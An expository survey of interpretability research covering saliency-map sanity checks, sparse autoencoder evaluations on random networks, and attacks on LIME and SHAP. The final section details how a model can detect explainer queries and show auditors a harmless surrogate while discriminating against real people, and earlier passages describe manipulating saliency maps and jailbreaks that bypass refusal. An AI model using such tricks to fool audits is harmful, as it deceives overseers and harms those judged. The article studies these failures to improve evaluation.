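# Recurring cycles of promise and disappointment in interpretability

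## What interpretability methods claim and how a claim is corrected

Interpretability is the part of machine learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes and why it produces its outputs. It is needed because, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reverse-engineer those mechanisms.

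Several of the best-known interpretability methods have similar histories. Researchers adopted a method and built on it, then someone ran a new test and found that the evidence for it was weaker than its users had assumed.

### A small network

3Blue1Brown's online mathematics lesson *But what is a Neural Network?* describes a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A *neuron* is a place that holds a number, called its *activation*. The neurons are arranged in *layers*. The 784 neurons in the first layer hold the pixel brightnesses, two middle layers have 16 neurons each, and the last layer has 10, one for each digit. The network's answer is the digit whose neuron has the highest activation.

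After the first layer, each neuron gets its activation from the layer before it:

a = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations in the previous layer. The *weights* w₁ to wₙ set how strongly each activation counts and in which direction. The *bias* b sets how large the sum must be before the neuron becomes active, and the function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The digit reader has 13,002 weights and biases in all, and nobody chooses them by hand.

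Training sets the network's weights and biases. The weights start out random, so the network's answers are worthless at first. 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* describes how to measure the error on a labelled image by taking the difference between each of the ten outputs and the value it should have had, squaring the differences and adding them up. The average over tens of thousands of images is the *cost*. The *gradient* of the cost is a list of 13,002 numbers, one for each weight or bias, giving how steeply the cost rises when that weight or bias increases slightly. Training lowers the cost by repeatedly taking a small step against the gradient. Interpretability also uses gradients to measure how steeply an output changes when a single pixel gets brighter.

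Language models have billions of weights and some other kinds of components, but they also pass numbers from layer to layer. Researchers usually treat the activations at one layer as a single vector, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and talk about directions in that space.

Once trained, the digit reader classifies about 96 per cent of new images correctly. 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network* finds almost no sign in the trained weights that the network builds digits up from edges. If this natural guess were right, the second layer would detect short edges, the third would assemble them into loops and lines, and the last would assemble those into digits, so that a loop above a stroke makes a 9. Instead, the weights leading into the second layer look close to random, and the network confidently outputs a 5 when the input is pure noise. The guess was wrong about this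 network even though it was plausible and consistent with the network's accuracy.

### What the methods promise

Interpretability methods can be grouped by what they attribute an output to. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes attribution to the input, the training data and the network's components.

Researchers apply *post-hoc explainers* to a finished model to find out which inputs drove a prediction. A *saliency map* marks the pixels in an image that, according to the method, mattered most. For the digit reader, it might highlight the crossbar of a 7. *LIME* fits a much simpler model to the network's behaviour around one input and uses that model to identify the important features. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presented LIME as a way to explain any classifier faithfully.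 *SHAP* divides a prediction among the input features using a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff.

*Influence functions* estimate how a prediction would change if one training example had been given more or less weight, or left out. They are attractive because they don't require retraining the network.

The remaining methods use the network's internal activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the activations. If a probe can tell from sixteen activations whether a digit contains a closed loop, researchers usually conclude that the network represents loops. In a *single-neuron reading*, the researcher collects the inputs that activate one neuron most strongly and names the neuron after what they have in common.

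With probes and single-neuron readings, researchers only observe activations, but they can also change them. In *ablation*, they remove or overwrite some activations to see what changes in the output. In *activation patching*, they copy activations from one run into another, say from a run on a 3 into a run on an 8, to see which parts change the answer. They use these tools to look for *circuits*, subsets of components that supposedly carry out a particular task.

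Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give an example of what an intervention can establish. When Anthropic researchers asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, an internal feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered Austin. When the researchers suppressed that feature and inserted one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. If they had misinterpreted the feature, this test could have exposed the error. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge one remaining weakness, which is that the features belonged to a substitute network the researchers had trained to imitate Claude, although the changed answer came from Claude itself.

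A drawback of studying single neurons is that many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things, so no one name fits. A leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. A 2026 overview of the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example: neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. Sixteen neurons would give 120 such pairs. The scheme works only when few concepts are present at once, since a cat on a chair would activate all three neurons and so also signal bread. Sharkey and colleagues say that superposition in real networks similarly requires each concept to be active only rarely.

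A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network, trained to undo the overlap by rewriting activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a *latent*. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one concept, but Šekrst and Geld observe that nothing in the training rewards this. The training score depends on reconstructing the activations from few latents, and people or other models name the latents afterwards.

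### Plausible, faithful, useful

Someone who explains a network may be claiming that the explanation is *plausible* (people find it convincing), *faithful* (it matches what the network computes) or *useful* (it helps people do some task better). In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that many researchers failed to separate plausibility from faithfulness, and they gave a hypothetical example in which usefulness and faithfulness also differ.

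Their imaginary system highlights words in a text as the reasons for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users find highlighted words more convincing than highlighted punctuation, so they trust the correct outputs more often and perform better. The highlighting helps them even though it has nothing to do with how the system arrived at its output.

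Conversely, a printout of the digit reader's 13,002 weights and biases, together with the formula, is perfectly faithful, but hardly anyone could use it. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded in 2016 that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. They instead required LIME to match the model's behaviour near the input in question.

Their experiments also show that usefulness and faithfulness require different evidence. To test usefulness, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw its predictions, 10 trusted it. After the students had also seen LIME's explanations, only 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. To test faithfulness, Ribeiro and colleagues used small logistic regressions and decision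 trees for which they knew which features mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those features. The students' improvement does not prove that LIME is faithful to networks in general, and the recovery rate comes from models that people can read without an explainer.

The difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one matters most when somebody acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome, worse than an unconvincing one.

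Faithfulness is also the hardest of the three to establish. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people and usefulness by counting people's mistakes, but nobody has an answer key for what a large network computes. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot replace one, because people who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures. These rest on different assumptions, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), and their results can vary by task or model.

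Some people who use these methods do not check whether the explanations are faithful. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, a small and possibly self-selected group. About 44 per cent reported that explanations had helped them significantly, yet 23.5 per cent had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The team also used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 56 per cent claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11 per cent included a user study, so published research more often leaves usefulness untested.

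Even the word "faithful" covers claims of different strength. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusal from the activations at some layer, the information is present there, but the model may not use it. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal on the prompts tested. That still does not make them *the* refusal mechanism, and the effect may vanish on a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the refusal. Joshi and colleagues find that interpretability papers often report correlations in causal language. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistics, lists four kinds of failure, one of which is this same fault of measuring a different quantity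 from the one the claim is about.

Most corrections in the field have shown that researchers had taken evidence for one claim as evidence for another. The same mistake remains a risk with new methods. In a *natural language autoencoder*, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, one copy of a model describes an activation in English, a second copy rebuilds the activation from the description, and training rewards an accurate rebuild. Šekrst and Geld object that an accurate rebuild shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. A description can do that and still be wrong about what the activation does. Anthropic reads the descriptions for general themes and corroborates findings with other methods before fully trusting them.

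### Episodes and tests

An *episode* here has three parts. Researchers come to trust a method, a test shows that the evidence for it is weaker than its users believed, and researchers then drop the method, narrow the claims they make with it, or repair it. Replacing a method only because another is faster does not count as an episode.

The test usually separates two interpretations that fit the original evidence equally well. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model with a neuron that drives the choice of a masculine article for "doctor". If every doctor in the data is a man and every man a doctor, the neuron could stand for "doctor" or for "male". The model is assigning gender by profession only if the neuron stands for "doctor", and that may be an unwanted bias. Sentences about men in other jobs would distinguish the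 two interpretations, but more data of the same kind would not.

Researchers have used ten kinds of test to correct claims about interpretability methods.

| Test | What researchers do | What a bad result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random networks | Run the method on a network with random weights | The method yields similar explanations where training has put nothing to explain |
| Attacks | Alter a model or an input so that the explanation changes and the relevant predictions do not | Somebody can manipulate the explanation separately from the behaviour it should explain |
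| Comparison of methods | Apply several methods to the same prediction | The methods disagree, and users have no agreed way to choose |
| Proofs | Derive what a method can deliver under stated assumptions | No method of that type can keep the promise in general |
| Control tasks | Train a probe on arbitrary labels | The probe can learn the task by itself, so high accuracy is weak evidence about the network |
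| New data | Repeat a reading on inputs from another source | The reading held only for the first dataset |
| Further interventions | Change other components, or the same ones in another way | The first effect had a different cause, or depended on how researchers intervened |
| Retraining | Remove training examples and train the network again | The estimated change does not match the real one |
| Measuring the remainder | Compare the original activations with the method's reconstruction | Part of what the network computes lies outside the explanation |
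| Simple baselines | Give a cheaper method the same job | The elaborate method adds little or nothing |

A bad result removes support for a claim but doesn't prove it false, and some bad results are easy to get. Jacovi and Goldberg stress that any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs. By that standard, a failure on ordinary cases counts for more than a counterexample that took great effort to construct.

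Several of the tests depend on a *baseline*, a simple or deliberately uninformative alternative that a method must beat for its result to count. For example, suppose a probe recovers some information from a trained network with 90 per cent accuracy. This is strong evidence that the network acquired the information through training if the same kind of probe scores 50 per cent on a network with random weights, but very weak evidence if it scores 88 per cent.

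## Tests on random networks: saliency maps, then sparse autoencoders

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method that shows what a network has learned should give very different output when random numbers replace the trained weights. Researchers ran this check on saliency maps in 2018, and two popular methods produced nearly the same maps for trained and random weights. Since 2025, versions of the check have also raised doubts about the scores researchers use to judge sparse autoencoders.

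### Gradient maps and their sharper successors

To make the simplest saliency map, a researcher takes S, the score that an image classifier gives its winning class, and computes the gradient of S with respect to the pixels x:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Each pixel's value in a saliency map is how steeply the model's score rises as that pixel alone gets brighter. For a linear model with two inputs, S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the map is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so any change to the weights changes the map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the method to deep networks in 2013.

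Raw gradient maps of photographs look grainy. Guided BackProp, which followed in 2014, gives much crisper ones by changing how the gradient is calculated. Software normally computes a gradient backwards from the output, one layer at a time. Most image networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. On the way back through a ReLU, the ordinary calculation passes the gradient on only if the neuron was active. Guided BackProp also blocks negative gradients, so only contributions that push the score up pass through each layer, and the result is no longer the gradient of the score.

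Other methods from these years also start from the gradient:

- *Gradient × input* multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value.
- *Integrated Gradients* averages the gradient over a series of images that fade from a reference image, often black, into the real one. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the two.
- *SmoothGrad* averages the maps of several copies of the image with random noise added.
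- *Grad-CAM* uses the last convolutional layer, in which each filter produces a coarse grid of activations covering the image. It weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids up and keeps the positive part.
- *Guided Grad-CAM* multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided BackProp map to get back the fine detail.

According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Guided BackProp looked ground-breaking when it came out. People had to judge its saliency maps mostly by appearance, because nobody knew which pixels a network relied on. A map that traced a bird's beak and wings seemed a good explanation of why the network had answered "bird".

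### The 2018 experiments

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, worked mainly with Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection. In *cascading randomization*, they randomized the weights of the layers nearest the output, recomputed the saliency map, and then did the same for each block further down until no learned weights remained after 17 steps. They also randomized single layers and left the rest intact. They repeated the tests on two smaller networks, one convolutional and one not, trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing.

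They compared the maps by eye and with several numerical measures. *Rank correlation* compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels, and they computed it with and without the plus and minus signs. The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) compares local patterns in two images. Another measure compared the directions of the edges. To check the measures, they compared real maps with pure noise and found a similarity close to zero.

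The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights did. Guided BackProp and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same on every network and dataset, however many layers were random. With Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks were randomized, but the signed rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

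In a further test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels instead of randomizing the weights. They trained networks on images of digits and clothing until each had memorized more than 95 per cent of its training set. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Their gradient and Grad-CAM maps again differed from those of networks trained on the correct labels. The Guided BackProp maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, and an analyst could easily have accepted them as a sensible explanation.

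In one example, they used a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of bones. They made a Guided BackProp map for one X-ray, then randomized all the network's weights and made another map for the same X-ray. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so neither could help a doctor find out why the trained network had misjudged a child's age.

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an *edge detector*, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no classifier or training data. The maps from Guided BackProp and its variants resembled that output most closely, so edges in the image are a likely source of those maps. People can easily mistake edges for an explanation because they often coincide with the parts of an object that people expect to matter.

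To see how edges get into a saliency map, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a tiny network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over an image, applies ReLU at every position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for the neighbouring positions where the ReLU is active. In an even patch of sky, the same positions are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the active positions change, so the gradient changes too, whatever the filter's weights are. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that deeper networks behave similarly. In the same year, Nie and colleagues reached a related theoretical conclusion, that Guided BackProp partly reconstructs the input image.

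Other researchers kept the network's predictions fixed and varied the input. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, recoded digit images from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of −1 to 0 and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate. The predictions were identical, yet gradient × input gave different maps, as did Integrated Gradients with an all-zero reference image. Raw gradients and Guided BackProp gave the same maps. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, found changes to photographs that were too small to see and didn't alter the predicted label, but moved the highlighted region. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, gave a picture of a dog the saliency map of a cat, with almost no change in any of the network's outputs. They did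 this with six methods and traced the effect to curvature, which can make the gradient's direction change sharply between nearly identical inputs. They found that smoothing the calculation largely restored the original maps. Without it, a gradient map can be correct about one image and useless for another that looks identical. The last two results required a deliberate attack, so they are weaker evidence against everyday use of saliency maps than the recoding result, because researchers routinely rescale their inputs.

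### Objections to the test

Some methods may look insensitive to the weights because of how they display their results. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, blamed the multiplication by the image in gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. In a picture of a white digit on black, gradient × input gives zero at every black pixel whatever the gradient is, so the digit's shape appears for any network. When they left the multiplication out of Integrated Gradients, the maps looked random from the third step of the cascade, and their SSIM with the original map was roughly half as high as with the multiplication.

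They also ran the test on BERT, a language model they had trained to tell positive from negative film reviews. The output of both versions of Integrated Gradients changed as soon as the weights did. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and researchers add up the importance of those numbers to get one value per word. Positive and negative values tend to cancel in the sum, so it retains little of the input's own pattern. A result on photographs therefore doesn't necessarily apply to text.

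Sundararajan and Taly pointed out in 2018 that Integrated Gradients passes the cascading test if one keeps the signs of its values. This agrees with the drop in signed rank correlation that Adebayo and colleagues had reported.

Guided BackProp also has defenders. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) treated the choice of task as a confounder. If a trained network relies on an object's outline and a random network also responds strongly to it, their saliency maps will look alike even if the method is sensitive to the weights. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks from images with several objects or parts of objects, so that different pixels would be relevant to each network. On these tasks, Guided BackProp did as well as the plain gradient.

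Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, made the most damaging criticism, which concerns the methods that do best. SSIM multiplies two factors, and for maps A and B the second is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. The test rewards low similarity, so a map with no information in it gets a nearly perfect score. In deep networks raw gradients behave statistically much like noise, and this may be part of the reason they do so well.

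Binder and colleagues also compared the test's ranking with a more direct measure of faithfulness. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the 30 patches that a map marked as most important and measured how far the network's prediction score fell. If the map is right, the score should fall a lot. Guided BackProp clearly beat the raw gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on this measure. This doesn't fully establish that Guided BackProp is faithful, because blurring an object's outline may lower almost any classifier's score, so an edge detector could do well too. Binder and colleagues also concede that partly blurred photographs are unlike the images used to train the network.

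They explain the clash by showing how much of a network survives when only its upper layers are randomized. Some networks have *skip connections*, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. When they randomized one late layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should then stay similar too, but the test would penalize it for that. Networks without skip connections have a milder form of the problem, because large activations from the untouched lower layers usually still dominate after random weighting. They prove that if some activations are at least ten times as large as an equal number of others, the smaller ones have at most about a 3 per cent chance of contributing more to an active neuron.

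Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model should change its explanation. They advise using the test only to pass or fail methods, never to rank those that pass. Their arguments explain why a good map might change only moderately during the early steps of a cascade, but explain less well why the X-ray maps were the same after every weight had become random.

The test has nevertheless become routine. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) introduced a version of gradient × input whose maps no longer show the outline of a handwritten 3 when the network is trained on random labels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the tests to networks that locate objects as well as name them, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used cascading randomization to check the maps of a new image classifier. Because noise passes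 the test best, designing a method to pass it is a doubtful strategy.

### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Researchers applied the same test to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in language models. An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to describe by hand, so researchers automate the work. One language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description of what they have in common. A model then uses the description to predict where else the latent will be active. If the predictions are good, the latent counts as interpretable.

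Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on several of the Pythia language models, choosing sizes between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. These are transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. They read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a vector called its *embedding*. Heap and colleagues used the trained models and three random counterparts:

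- the model as it was before training began;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread;
- the same replacement, but with the trained embeddings left in place.

They also needed a control in which the score ought to fail. They kept the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with new random numbers every time the token occurred, so that no token had a stable meaning.

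They scored 100 latents from each SAE by how well each latent's description separated tokens that activated it from tokens that did not. In the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. High average scores were therefore no evidence that the SAE had found anything the model had learned.

The overlap isn't universal. The random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low. Bricken and colleagues had found in 2023 that such scores separated trained single-layer transformers from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted far more structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suspect that language is a special case because useful concepts, like the words for them, appear rarely in text, while a useful concept in chess may be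 present much of the time.

Latents in the random models could score so well because many of them responded to a single token, such as "trainers", "papers" or "tasks", which made them easy to describe. Even a random network treats the same token in much the same way each time. For a single layer without ReLU, suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a list of concepts of which only a few are present and D turns the list into a vector. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The same few concepts are present and only their directions have changed, so an SAE can still find them. Like the edges in a Guided BackProp map, these latents come mostly from the input.

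Heap and colleagues then measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across different tokens. The spread grew from early to late layers in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in the random models. Some latents in the trained models responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. The SAE latents therefore differed between trained and random models in a way that the average interpretability score did not capture. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs find only what random networks also contain.

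### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

A related test from February 2026 used a trained language model but kept parts of the SAE at or near their random starting values. An SAE has an *encoder*, which decides which latents are active, and a *decoder*, which holds the direction each latent stands for. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. They froze the encoder in one version and the decoder in another. In the third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions, which limited them to a turn of about 37 degrees. If standard scores reflect how well an SAE has learned the model's concepts, the ordinary SAEs should score much higher than the restricted ones.

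The main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. To measure interpretability, one copy of GPT-4o-mini described each of 200 latents, and another used the description to predict which of 100 text passages activated the latent. Half of the passages did. The predictions averaged 90 per cent correct for ordinary SAEs of one common design and 88 per cent for soft-frozen ones. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 70 per cent.

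The probing test measures whether a classifier can recognize a concept, such as a text's sentiment or programming language, from the one or five latents most closely associated with it. Guessing scores 0.50. The editing test measures whether swapping latent values can change one fact without disturbing others. For example, the researchers replace latent values for "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". If the edit works as intended, the model places Paris in Japan but still says that its people speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

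| SAE version | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the frozen versions match the trained SAEs, but their own figures are less one-sided. The headline comparison uses whichever frozen version did best on each score, and no single version matched the trained SAE on all of them. Over three runs of each set-up in two language models, the fully trained SAE did significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. An edit that did nothing would average about 0.5 on the editing scores, because it would change no facts and disturb none, and the frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely above that. In a later layer of Gemma and in the second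 model, Llama-3-8B, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.54, so those editing comparisons reveal little about either kind of SAE.

The soft-frozen version did best on interpretability and editing, and it is also the least random of the three. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept's direction has practically no chance of lying within 37 degrees of any of the random starting directions, and infer that the soft-frozen latents cannot line up with the model's concepts. But they can still line up in part, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to something learned (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), which may be enough for a trained encoder to use.

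Even so, the results weaken the claim that a good score proves an SAE has found a model's concepts. With tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by luck, and a fully random decoder came within 0.03 of a trained one on the single-latent probing test. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design also train the frozen versions and report the gap on each score separately.

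### What a random-network test can rule out

These tests are appealing because they don't require knowing which pixels or concepts a network uses. If an explanation would have been the same without any training, it isn't evidence of what the network learned and can't help find a fault that training introduced. It may still reflect the network's architecture, as Adebayo and colleagues note, and could be useful to someone studying that architecture.

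A failed test applies only to the output that was compared. Integrated Gradients can fail on photographs when the signs of its attributions are removed, yet pass on text, and an average over 100 latents can hide the few that reflect something learned. After a failure, it often makes sense to look for a measure that does separate the trained network from the random one, as Heap and colleagues did.

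Passing these tests shows only that the method's output depends on the network's weights or, if an SAE beats its frozen versions, that training helped. It doesn't show that the explanation is faithful. Suppose a researcher shuffled the pixels of every gradient map in the same way. The rank correlation between the trained and random networks' maps wouldn't change, so the shuffled maps would pass whenever the originals did, even though almost every pixel would be in the wrong place.

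## LIME and SHAP under attack, comparison and proof

LIME and SHAP need only a model's outputs, whereas gradient-based saliency maps require access to a network's weights. People can therefore use LIME and SHAP on any model they can query, including decision trees and commercial systems whose workings are secret. Since 2020, researchers have shown that a dishonest developer can manipulate the explanations both methods produce, that the two methods' results often conflict with those of other explanation methods, and that SHAP values do not in general show how a model's output would change if one feature changed.

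### How LIME and SHAP work

To explain a model's prediction f(x), LIME makes many altered copies of the input x, for instance by adding random noise to each feature, and records the model's prediction for every copy. It then fits a linear model g to these predictions by minimizing

Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the copies x′. The weight π(x′) = exp(−D(x, x′)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between copy and original grows, so nearby copies count most. The coefficients of g are the explanation, and including Ω(g), the number of features that g uses, keeps it short.

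SHAP's payoff-sharing rule comes from Lloyd Shapley, who published it in 1953. The features are the players. For any set S of features, v(S) is the model's average prediction when the features in S keep their values from x and the others take values from a *background* dataset, usually a sample of the training data. With d features, feature j receives

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

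where the sum runs over every set S of the other features. This amounts to revealing the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how far the prediction moves when feature j appears. With two features there are only two orders:

φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})]

Suppose a lender's model looks only at whether applicants have a steady income and whether they have savings. It gives a 0.1 probability of approval to people with neither, 0.3 to people with savings only, 0.5 to people with income only and 0.9 to people with both. If the four groups are equally common, the average prediction is 0.45. It is 0.7 among people with income and 0.6 among people with savings. For an applicant who has both, the SHAP values are

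- income: ½ (0.7 − 0.45) + ½ (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.275
- savings: ½ (0.6 − 0.45) + ½ (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.175

The SHAP values add up to 0.45, the gap between this applicant's 0.9 and the average prediction. If LIME used one copy of each kind, weighted them equally and ignored the penalty Ω, its coefficients would be 0.5 for income and 0.3 for savings. With nearly all the weight close to the applicant, they would approach 0.6 and 0.4, the amounts the prediction would fall if the applicant lost only the income or only the savings. Both methods rank income first, but LIME's coefficients are slopes, while SHAP values are shares of the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average.

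For a model with d features, an exact SHAP calculation needs 2^(d−1) sets of the other features for each feature, so the software usually samples them. The most common version, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear model much as LIME does, with weights chosen to recover the Shapley values.

Both methods appealed partly because developers could keep their most accurate model and explain it afterwards. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, also gave a theoretical argument for it. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the attributions add up to the prediction, absent features get zero, and a feature never loses credit when its contribution to the model grows. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) reports that SHAP spread to clinical trials, intensive-care alerts and cancer diagnosis. *Towards Rigorous Explainability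 by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) quotes a count of more than 34,000 citations for the SHAP paper by May 2025.

### An attack through unrealistic inputs

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagine a company that wants to use a discriminatory model for bail or credit decisions and must let regulators query it. The company can exploit the fact that the explainers' altered copies rarely look like real records. Random noise can produce a 20-year-old who has spent 30 years in prison, and SHAP's substitutions can combine one person's age with another's criminal history. An ordinary classifier can learn to recognize such records. The company therefore deploys a model e with two parts:

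e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f discriminates and ψ uses only harmless features. Real people get f's decisions, but most of the outputs that LIME and SHAP analyse come from ψ.

Slack and colleagues made f as biased as possible by having it use only race or gender. They tested the attack on three datasets: COMPAS, with records of 6,172 defendants in Florida; Communities and Crime, with 1,994 American communities; and German Credit, with 1,000 loan applicants. The harmless part ψ relied on one decoy feature or on a combination of two. On the unmodified f, both explainers correctly ranked the protected feature first. The table gives the percentage of test cases in which the attack removed the protected feature from first place.

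| Dataset | Protected feature | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100 | 84 | 67 |
| Communities and Crime | Share of white residents | 100 | 100 | 71 |
| German Credit | Gender | 91 | 85 | Not tested |

LIME then ranked the protected feature second or third about as often as features the model never used. With two decoys, it ranked them first and second in nearly every case. SHAP was harder to fool because its attributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which tends to spread credit over several features when no single one explains the output.

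The model built to fool LIME made the same decisions as f on every test case, but the one built to fool SHAP matched f on only 91 per cent of cases in COMPAS, 80 per cent in German Credit and 75 per cent in Communities and Crime. The second model sometimes misclassified a real record as a query from an explainer and so treated it fairly.

These results are strong evidence against accepting a clean LIME or SHAP explanation as proof that an untrusted company's model is fair. An auditor could still have caught this model without an explainer by comparing its decisions for each group, because the attack leaves most or all of the discriminatory decisions on real records in place.

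The attack is weaker evidence about models from honest developers, who don't build in a switch of this kind. But their models also produce outputs for unrealistic inputs, and the training data do little to determine those outputs. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, analyse a simple case in which two features always have the same value in real data, although SHAP still queries the model on records in which they differ. For a class of simple step functions, they prove that the SHAP values for one record cannot rule out any pattern of predictions on the other real records, because for every such pattern, some behaviour on the impossible records would produce the same SHAP values.

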